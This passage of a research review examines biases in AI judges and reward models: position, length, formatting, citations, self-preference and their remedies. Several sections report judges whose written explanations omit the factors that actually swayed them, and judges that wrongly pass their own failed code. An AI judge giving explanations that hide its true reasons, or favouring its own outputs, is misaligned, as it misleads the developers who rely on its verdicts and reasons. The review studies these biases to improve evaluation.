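Suppose a judge scores answers by quality but adds a fixed bonus to whichever comes first. Every pair gets the same bonus, but swapping the order changes the verdict only when the two quality scores differ by less than the bonus, because then whichever answer comes first wins. When the gap is larger, the better answer wins in both orders.

Shi and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and measured the quality gap as the distance between the model's win rate and 50%. Position consistency rose as the gap widened, whether judges compared two answers or three. Answer length was barely related to consistency.

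However, part of the pattern follows from how the win rates were calculated. The researchers took them from the same verdicts and counted each flipped pair as half a win. If 60% of a model's pairs flip, its win rate can't be higher than 40% + 30% = 70%, even if it wins all the remaining pairs. Large gaps can therefore only appear where flips are rare, whatever causes the flips.

Pairs with a known winner are a better check because the gap in quality between the two answers doesn't depend on the judge. The JudgeBench flip rates fit the explanation because they fell for the two strongest judges but rose for most of the weaker ones, which presumably had trouble distinguishing the better answer from the worse one.

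Two features of language models may explain the bonus. The first is causal attention, which means that a model processing a word can draw only on the words before it. Its processing of the second answer can therefore take the first answer into account, but not the other way round. The second feature is position encoding, which gives the model information about each word's position. Common encodings tend to weaken the connection between distant words, which could favour the answer nearest to the verdict. These two influences could work against each other, which would fit the changing preferences that Shi and colleagues observed, but their study did not test either cause. They point out that remedies that work inside the model are impractical for closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot access.

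### What judging both orders fixes

The usual remedy, which needs no such access, is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and to count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did on MT-Bench. Neither position then has an advantage in the totals, but the number of judge calls doubles. For longer lists, Shi and colleagues rotated the answers so that each appeared once in every position, which takes as many calls as there are answers.

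If a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, though, judging both orders can't show which answer is better, and the effect on measured accuracy depends on how the benchmark treats ties. On MT-Bench, judging both orders raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points for all five judges Soumik tested, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, it lowered accuracy for all five, and GPT-4o's fell from 73% to 62%.

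Soumik advises against turning flipped verdicts into ties on benchmarks like LLMBar, but the lower score there comes largely from how ties are scored. People labelled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, so a judge can score higher by declaring more ties. LLMBar has no ties, so every tie counts as an error. Suppose a judge chooses a different answer on 20% of LLMBar pairs when the order is swapped. One of its two verdicts on each pair is right, so judging in a single order earns about ten points from these pairs on average. Calling them ties loses all ten, though the judge is no worse at telling good answers from bad. Choosing a winner at random for these pairs would recover the ten points on average without favouring either position.

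In training, a developer could instead drop the flipped pairs, since their labels reflect order more than quality. The remaining pairs would be easier than the original set, and the policy would get less feedback on small differences in quality.

### Length: natural pairs and padded answers

Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges. They measured it as the correlation, across MT-Bench pairs, between the verdict and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that verbosity had become much less of a practical concern than in 2023, but warned that they had tested only one prompt and one measure.

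Soumik padded answers and got a different result. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, then expanded them to an average of 178 words under instructions to elaborate without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the scores for a basic prompt, a prompt that required step-by-step analysis, and a combined method that added a rubric and judged each pair in both orders.

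| Judge | Basic prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the basic prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the concise ones. Claude's score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more of the 50 comparisons than the longer one, which could easily be chance, and the sign changed with both other prompts.

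The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the supposed expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. As a check, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. This rules out a general preference for short answers, but a judge that only counted words would also have passed.

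Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, but the two studies ranked them differently. Claude Sonnet 4, the only one that noticeably preferred short answers in Soumik's experiment, has the highest correlation in Norman's, at 0.0035. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's experiment, has one of the lowest, at 0.0011.

One reason is that the studies measure different things. A correlation on natural pairs mixes the effect of length with the effects of other features that vary with length. A fair judge will show a positive correlation if the longer answers in the sample are often better, and a judge with a strong bias towards length can show no correlation if they are often worse. The padding experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of length.

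The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically produce values of around 0.02 in either direction if length had no effect, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The way the two orders were combined could explain this. Suppose the first answer is 100 words longer and wins. After the swap, the same answer wins from the second position, so the length difference should change from +100 to −100. If the calculation kept it at +100, the two verdicts would cancel out, and every consistent judge would have a correlation near zero however much it favoured longer answers. The paper's definition doesn't specify how swapped pairs enter the calculation. Until someone recomputes the figures from the individual verdicts, they are weak evidence that judges ignore length.

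Newer judges reject some kinds of padding. When Zhao and colleagues added filler to answers to factual questions, the padded version won none of the 400 comparisons judged by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek V4-Flash. The unpadded version won between 92% and nearly 100% of them, and the rest were ties. But obvious filler is easier to penalise than the fluent elaboration in Soumik's pairs, so the two experiments can't show whether judges have improved or the padding was just cruder.

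### Markdown and citations

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges, and about the same effect as length on Llama. Each of 50 pairs presented the same content once in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, and once in plain prose. Soumik tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Without ties, a preference of 0.76 means that markdown wins 88% of the time.

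Markdown can make an answer easier to use, so a preference for it is not necessarily a mistake. The preference was strongest where structure is most useful. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, little more than chance, so they had no clear shared preference for the judges to reproduce. With only 60 human verdicts, the 57% could be off by more than ten points.

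Citations are a harder case because checkable sources often make an answer better. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues published TraceJudgeBench, a set of tests for AI judges that evaluate answers displaying evidence. One test uses 200 questions that require combining facts from different articles, such as whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers in a pair give the same conclusion and evidence, but one repeats the evidence in a block with source titles and citation marks.

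GPT-5.5 chose the answer with added citations in 85.8% of comparisons and rated the rest as ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the answer with citations 50.9% of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Results were similar on questions about company finances.

The researchers then added parts of the citation block separately. GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with only source names added in 59% of comparisons. When the addition repeated the evidence without naming sources, GPT-5.5 preferred the plain answer 84% of the time. The names therefore seem to matter most, and length can't explain the preference.

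If the judge's task were only to assess correctness, the 85.8% would be an error, because the judge should have declared ties. But its instructions were to choose the better answer overall, and a reader might reasonably prefer one that names its sources. In a related test on pairs with natural differences in citation, two annotators marked 183 of 200 pairs as equivalent. Their instructions were about correctness, so their labels don't show that people would have no preference.

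The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared four methods of answering 200 questions. Two of the methods gave full answers, one with citations and one without. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and ties counted as half a win, the method with citations won 98% of its comparisons with the other three, and the one without citations won 67%.

### Telling judges to ignore presentation

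Zhao and colleagues tested four increasingly strict instructions to disregard presentation, an obvious remedy, and found that they can also make judges miss real differences between answers. They wrote 100 pairs in which both answers reach the right conclusion, but the answer with citations leaves out a step in the evidence. In one pair, both answers correctly say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain answer includes the fact that connects the group living there to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs.

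The table shows how often each judge chose the plain answer across both orders. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore presentation | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
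| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The sharp drop in the last column mostly reflects judges following instructions, since that prompt told them to declare a tie whenever both answers were correct and differed only in details such as supporting evidence. The column before it is more informative, because that prompt told judges to put correctness first but to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma still declared ties on 21% to 57% of comparisons, most of which involved a difference that both annotators had recognised.

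Even without a warning, the citations in these pairs misled almost no judge. Like order, citations seem to matter mainly when two answers are close. In another 100 pairs, the plain answer was only slightly more specific, and the annotators mostly saw a tie. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 50.5% of these comparisons. The mild warning, which told judges not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited, reduced this rate to zero for all three commercial judges. It lowered the results in the table above by no more than three points, so it seems to offer a much better trade-off than the stricter prompts.

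This result may not carry over to other tasks or wordings. With the "correctness first" prompt, Claude chose the better answer in 94% of 50 pairs about company finances, compared with 71.5% in the table, while DeepSeek fell to 46%. Most of the tests also used only one wording for each level of strictness.

A prompt that reduces one bias can increase another. In Soumik's tests, the prompt that required step-by-step analysis reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The same prompt moved GPT-4o from almost no preference about length to a clear preference for longer answers.

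### Removing presentation before the comparison

A developer can remove presentation before the judge compares the answers, instead of telling the judge to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues did this with a method called TRACE. First, a model converts both answers into records with fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The model leaves out source titles, citation marks and document labels. Then the judge compares the two records without access to the original answers.

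On the 100 pairs with a missing step, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. On pairs with equivalent content, the three commercial judges declared a tie every time. In the ranking test with GPT-5.5, the cited version's score fell from 98% to 83.2%, while the plain version's rose from 67% to 83.0%. When a citation block accompanied a wrong answer, the three commercial judges still chose the correct answer in 93% to 98% of comparisons.

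The method's success depends on what goes into the record. An earlier version kept only the information needed to judge correctness, and it could lose differences in supporting evidence along with the citations. The successful version has a field for missing support, which is what separates the two answers in the test pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the first step may therefore do much of the judging itself. The high scores don't show that the method would work as well for qualities without their own field.

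TRACE used about four times as many tokens as a single comparison and cost five to six times as much, or roughly $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Its first step, extracting the content, can also introduce mistakes. Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for auditing judges but do not consider it ready for routine use. For markdown alone, Soumik recommends a simpler version of the same idea, putting all answers into the same format before judging.

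### Whether explanations mention the real reason

Developers often read a judge's written explanation to check its verdict, but this works only if the explanation mentions what influenced the judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false labels. It took 100 pairs of explanations written for lay readers and 100 pairs of creative texts, labelled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. The six judges were mostly models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku.

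For the lay explanations, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. For the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) found the same omission in an earlier test of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

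Two judges mentioned the dates more often, but only on some tasks. When judging the lay explanations, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, yet swapping the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the creative texts, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of cases, although the shifts were nearly as large.

By contrast, when the three judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test chose an answer with citations, nearly all the reasons the researchers checked mentioned sources or citations, often describing the answer as better supported or easier to verify. *Justice or Prejudice?* similarly notes in its discussion that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but did not mention being influenced when told that an answer was a revised version.

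A possible explanation is that judges mention a feature when it seems like a good reason to prefer an answer. Good sources fit that description, and a recent date is a plausible reason to prefer a factual explanation but not a story. These studies did not run the same test for order, length or markdown.

Even when a judge's explanation explicitly mentions a feature, that doesn't prove the feature decided the verdict. GPT-5.5 also referred to sources or citations in 96.5% of its explanations for ties, where they had made no difference to the outcome. Zhao and colleagues' prompts asked for the winner before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. Swapping or removing the feature and rerunning the comparison is a more reliable check than reading the explanation.

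## Whether judges favour their own answers when quality is held equal

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good one by another model. It is harder to measure than a bias towards length or formatting, because researchers can add headings to an answer without changing its content, but having another model write the answer would change the content too. A strong model that picks its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time may have no bias if its answers are better on 90% of the questions.

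*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made the problem widely known. Models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared their own summaries of news articles with those from other sources. The better a model was at identifying its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and fine-tuning strengthened both. This suggested that judges recognise their own writing and reward it.

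Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler explanation, that judges prefer familiar text. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each of the n words in the text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as picking from ten equally likely words. Models write by choosing words to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them. If this explanation is right, a judge should favour another model's text as much as its own when the two are equally predictable. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, describe the cause as still contested.

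We can't tell from either explanation how often the preference is a mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that early tests did not check judges' preferences against known answers, so a judge that was right to prefer its own answer could be counted as biased.

### Replacing a wrong answer with another wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues looked only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. Picking its own answer is then always an error, but self-preference isn't the only possible cause. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to see which of two answers is right. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeated the comparison:

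Δ(x) = s(x, a_J, r) − s(x, a_K, r)

Here s is the probability that judge J picks the first answer over the second, averaged over both orders. The question x and the better answer r stay the same, a_J is the judge's own wrong answer, and a_K is another model's wrong answer. If the judge is guessing, both probabilities are about 50% and Δ is about zero.

They applied this test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Most of the judges were open models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how often some of these judges picked a wrong answer over a better one.

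| Judge | Task | Own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Short programs (MBPP+) | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 |
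| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The full results indicate that 89.6%, the paper's best-known figure, is the share of measured self-preference that disappears under the test. It is the average relative reduction across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out the news summaries. The introduction attributes this share to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract, however, can be read as saying that 89.6% survives the test.

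This figure is a share of the rate at which judges pick their own wrong answers, and that rate would be zero only for a judge that never made a mistake. Across the same 50 combinations, judges picked their own wrong answer 39% of the time on average and another model's wrong answer 34% of the time. Most of their errors therefore came from a lack of skill, but an average self-preference of about five percentage points remained, and it was statistically significant in roughly half of the combinations.

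The difference also rose steadily with model size among the Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the largest. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so the 19.3-point figure is based on only 50 wrong answers.

The researchers also retested the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, and the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick the worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. But the other models compared with GPT-4 were newer ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. A newer model's summary may be only slightly worse than the alternative, so a judge could more easily prefer it by mistake. The reversal casts doubt on the 2024 result but doesn't show that these judges disfavour their own work.

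### Failures that a program can confirm

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models from 2025 answer prompts and then judge every model's answers, including their own. In two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a program could check the criteria. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the judge read a solution to a programming problem and decided whether it would pass a particular test. There were 177 problems and 5,685 tests.

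For each judge J and each model G that wrote answers, the researchers calculated a false-positive rate, the share of G's failures that J wrongly passed. They then compared the judge's rate on its own failures with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

ratio = FPR(J, J) / mean of FPR(J, G) over unrelated models G

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench.

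| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |

GPT-5 can have a ratio of 20 and still be right 97% of the time because its own code rarely fails. Its code failed 337 tests, and it wrongly judged 128 of those failures as passes. It judged 12 models on 5,685 tests each, or about 68,000 verdicts, so these 128 errors were only 0.2% of the total. Even if GPT-5 had passed all of its own failures, its accuracy would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore barely reflects how a strong judge treats its own mistakes.

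The ratio is also large because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it passed other models' failures much more often.

Another possible reason is that a strong model's failures are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one similar model at a time, using only tests both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each comparison used 209 to 247 tests, so the margins of error are wide, but even the lowest plausible ratio was about 3.

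But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing its solution, it may misunderstand it the same way when judging, so its own faulty code will look correct while another model's may not. GPT-5 would then give its own code undeserved credit without recognising it or preferring it for being its own. The results for GPT-oss-120B, also made by OpenAI, fit this explanation. It passed GPT-5's failed programs at 9.0 times the rate for unrelated models' failures, and its own at 6.0 times that rate.

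The researchers also tested the two older explanations, self-recognition and familiarity, on nine open models. When these judges identified code as their own, they passed their own failing programs 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models. When they did not, the ratio was 0.72. This fits the link between self-recognition and self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues had reported, although a judge may also be more inclined to claim code that looks correct. Familiarity did not fully explain the effect, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity. On IFEval, both effects were much weaker, and only a few judges showed clear self-preference of any kind.

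### Effects on HealthBench scores

HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgement and can't be checked by a program, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference. For each judge and model, they subtracted the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models. The result measures how much the judge favours that model relative to the others.

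With quality held equal, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own 1.5 points higher. Gemma 3 4B favoured its own answers most, by 10.9 points, while Gemma 3 12B scored its own 2.1 points lower. A difference of four or five points could change the ranking of leading models.

Part of the largest bonus, which Gemma 3 4B gave itself, probably has nothing to do with authorship. It was one of the weaker models on this benchmark, and six other judges, including Qwen and Llama models, also overrated it by three to five points. Most of these judges underrated GPT-5, which had the highest reference score. Judges that miss many differences in quality tend to push all scores towards the middle, which gives weak models too much credit. The bonus GPT-5 gave itself is harder to explain this way, because pushing the highest score towards the middle would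 lower it. The two Claude judges also overrated GPT-5, but by only 1.0 and 1.9 points.

### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour models from its own family, such as a smaller model by the same developer. Gemma 3 4B gave the two larger Gemma models bonuses of 8.5 and 5.8 points on HealthBench, but the two Llama judges showed no strong preference for each other. Models in the same family often share training data, so family preference is hard to separate from preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data that it or a related model generated.

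Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models each caption 4,500 images and then score all the captions. They put every judge's scores on a common scale and compared how different judges had rated the same captions. All 12 models rated their own captions more highly than the average judge did. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other models in the LLaVA family, which share components and training data.

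Because this comparison uses other judges' ratings of the same captions, a judge doesn't appear to favour itself just because its captions are good. But the final figures are in standard deviations of the judges' ratings. A value of 3 means that a judge differed greatly from the others relative to that spread, even if the gap was only a small fraction of a point on the original scale.

### Pairs that two other judges score as equal

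Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant without an answer key. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

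β = ρ − ρ₀

Among pairs that contain the judge's own answer, ρ is the share in which the judge picks that answer in both presentation orders. For the baseline ρ₀, the researchers take pairs of equal quality written by two other models and designate one answer in each pair as the target. ρ₀ is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the target in both orders.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. The difference, β, is 0.307, the highest of the 20 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was second at 0.226, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lowest at −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias either way. Stronger models were not consistently fairer.

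These results depend on the two scoring judges, whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. That is more than twice the threshold for counting two answers as equal, so many "equal" pairs may differ in quality. Three experts checked the scoring by grouping 1,000 answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. This supports the scoring in general, but doesn't show whether its errors favour particular models.

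Such errors would bias β directly. If both scorers overrated Claude's answers by half a point, they would be paired with slightly better ones, and Claude would seem to disfavour itself whenever it judged correctly. If the scorers underrated a model, its correct verdicts would look like self-preference. Yang and colleagues say they excluded relatives of the scorers, but two of the 20 models are Gemma models from Google, which also makes Gemini.

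The baseline doesn't remove this problem. The researchers intended it to cancel general preferences for a style or length, but their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. A judge that is consistent on a pair picks the target once and rejects it once. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, so it can't exceed 0.5, whatever style or length the judge prefers.

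A judge that favours detailed answers and also writes them will have a positive β, even if it treats equally detailed answers by other models the same way. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the judge's choices with those of other judges on the same pairs of answers.

Some of the negative values are even less informative. When one answer was at least 2.5 points better than the other, Kimi-K2-Thinking picked the better one only 51% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 55%. In close comparisons that included their own answers, each picked its own in both presentation orders less than 1% of the time. They were probably choosing mostly by position, or failing to follow the required one-letter format.

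### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues published an experiment that removed the models' writing style by having them choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Their choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

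Every model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, with a gap of 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. But most other judges also gave high scores to these two models' selections. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for each judge's generosity and the quality of each model's selections:

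score = constant + β × own + judge + selecting model + individual selection + error

Here "own" is 1 when a judge rates its own selection and 0 otherwise. After the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, β was 0.003 points, or practically zero. An analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ by judge also found no significant average preference, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others disfavour them.

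In a second experiment, each judge rated 40 of its own selections and 40 selections by other models, which it had previously scored about equally. The prompt described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by 0.43 points on average, while the true author made no significant difference. GPT-5.5 scored selections lower when they were labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored them higher when they were labelled as its own.

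The effect was smaller on more realistic material. When the same models rated 90 research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label seems to change what a judge expects from the text, which doesn't always raise the score.

Most evaluations don't tell the judge who wrote an answer. The risk of self-preference is greater when a model reviews and revises its own drafts, since the conversation often shows that it wrote them. Developers can reduce this risk by presenting the draft in a new conversation without naming its author.

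### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different ways of summarising the same kind of error. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of those by unrelated models. That is a ratio of 20 or a gap of 36 points, and by Roytburg and colleagues' calculation only 5% of the self-preference would disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 22.3% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.7, and 59% of its self-preference would disappear. The averages in Roytburg and colleagues' data, 39% and 34%, give a ratio of 1.1.

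A judge's skill affects both summaries. A weak judge makes many errors on everyone's answers, so its errors on its own answers hardly stand out. As a judge improves, its errors on other models' answers become rare, and the ratio can rise even if it treats its own answers no more leniently. In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval tests, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63. Results from the small open models in the first study therefore may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026. None of these studies tested a model released after April 2026.

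Using only open models on IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked answers against criteria or gave a score. Judges may identify their own answer more easily when they see both at once.

The result probably depends most on the choice of control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed its own failed code 1.8 times as often as that of unrelated models, treated its own and others' failures about equally on HealthBench criteria, and strongly disfavoured its own answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment on everyday requests. These results are compatible because the controls differ. The code comparison used other models' failures, which may involve different mistakes, while Yang and colleagues used answers that two other judges considered equally good.

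For a developer choosing a judge, one that misses its own mistakes is as harmful as one that favours its own answers, because both give those answers undeserved credit. Hiding the author or changing the writing style might reduce favouritism by stopping the judge from recognising its own work, but it won't help the judge notice a mistake it would make again.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from different families should help with both problems, as long as the judges make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 judging alone passed its own failed answers 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. With the panel as judge, this ratio fell to 4.2. For Claude Sonnet's failed answers, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where self-preference was already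 weak, the changes were not statistically significant.

The panel passes a test only if at least three of its five members do, so whenever it wrongly passed GPT-5's code, at least two judges from other families had made the same mistake. Given the remaining ratio of 4.2, GPT-5's failures must be unusually hard to detect, so part of its original ratio of 20 was not self-preference. The remaining ratio also shows a limit of panels, since a majority vote can't correct an error that most members share.

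The researchers conclude that accurate members contribute most to reducing self-preference, but their analysis doesn't support this. They used statistics on 2,497 possible panels to predict the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's combined verdicts. Panels with more accurate members had higher averages, as GPT-5's result would suggest.

Koyama and colleagues also report that combining several image-caption judges reduced the bias without reducing performance. The main drawback is that a panel of five needs five verdicts for every answer.

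### Scoring by dimension and changing activations

Yang and colleagues tested a cheaper remedy. They had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than make one overall choice, and the answer picked most often won. Across the four models with the highest β, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose β fell by 69.9%. The average fall for the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% figure. The judges remained about as good as before at recognising clearly better answers.

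Having the judge reason in writing before its verdict was less reliable, and sometimes increased β slightly in the same experiment. Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results. On MMLU, written reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's remaining self-preference from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but on MATH-500 it raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 9.4 to 18.9.

A more direct approach is to change the judge's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models decided which summary was better. In one version of the method, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for biased and unbiased verdicts. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the judge's activations during new comparisons.

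Three of the four vectors tested reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly preferred its own summary, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the verdicts in which it had rightly done so. Two of the three left most verdicts that correctly favoured GPT-3.5 unchanged, so they seem mainly to have made the judge pick the other model's summary, regardless of which was better.

Further training with DPO was more selective, reversing 49% of the unjustified verdicts for the judge's own summary but only 11% of the justified ones. However, the researchers had trained the judge on examples of both kinds, so it may have partly memorised the right verdicts. A simple warning in the prompt about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified verdicts.

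## What reward models learn besides quality

Unlike a prompted judge, a reward model gets no instructions about what to look for. It learns what to reward from its preference pairs and from the language model it is built on, and either can lead it to reward things other than quality. Researchers can check for this by comparing its scores for carefully chosen answers before anyone uses the reward model to train a policy.

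### When a feature is spurious

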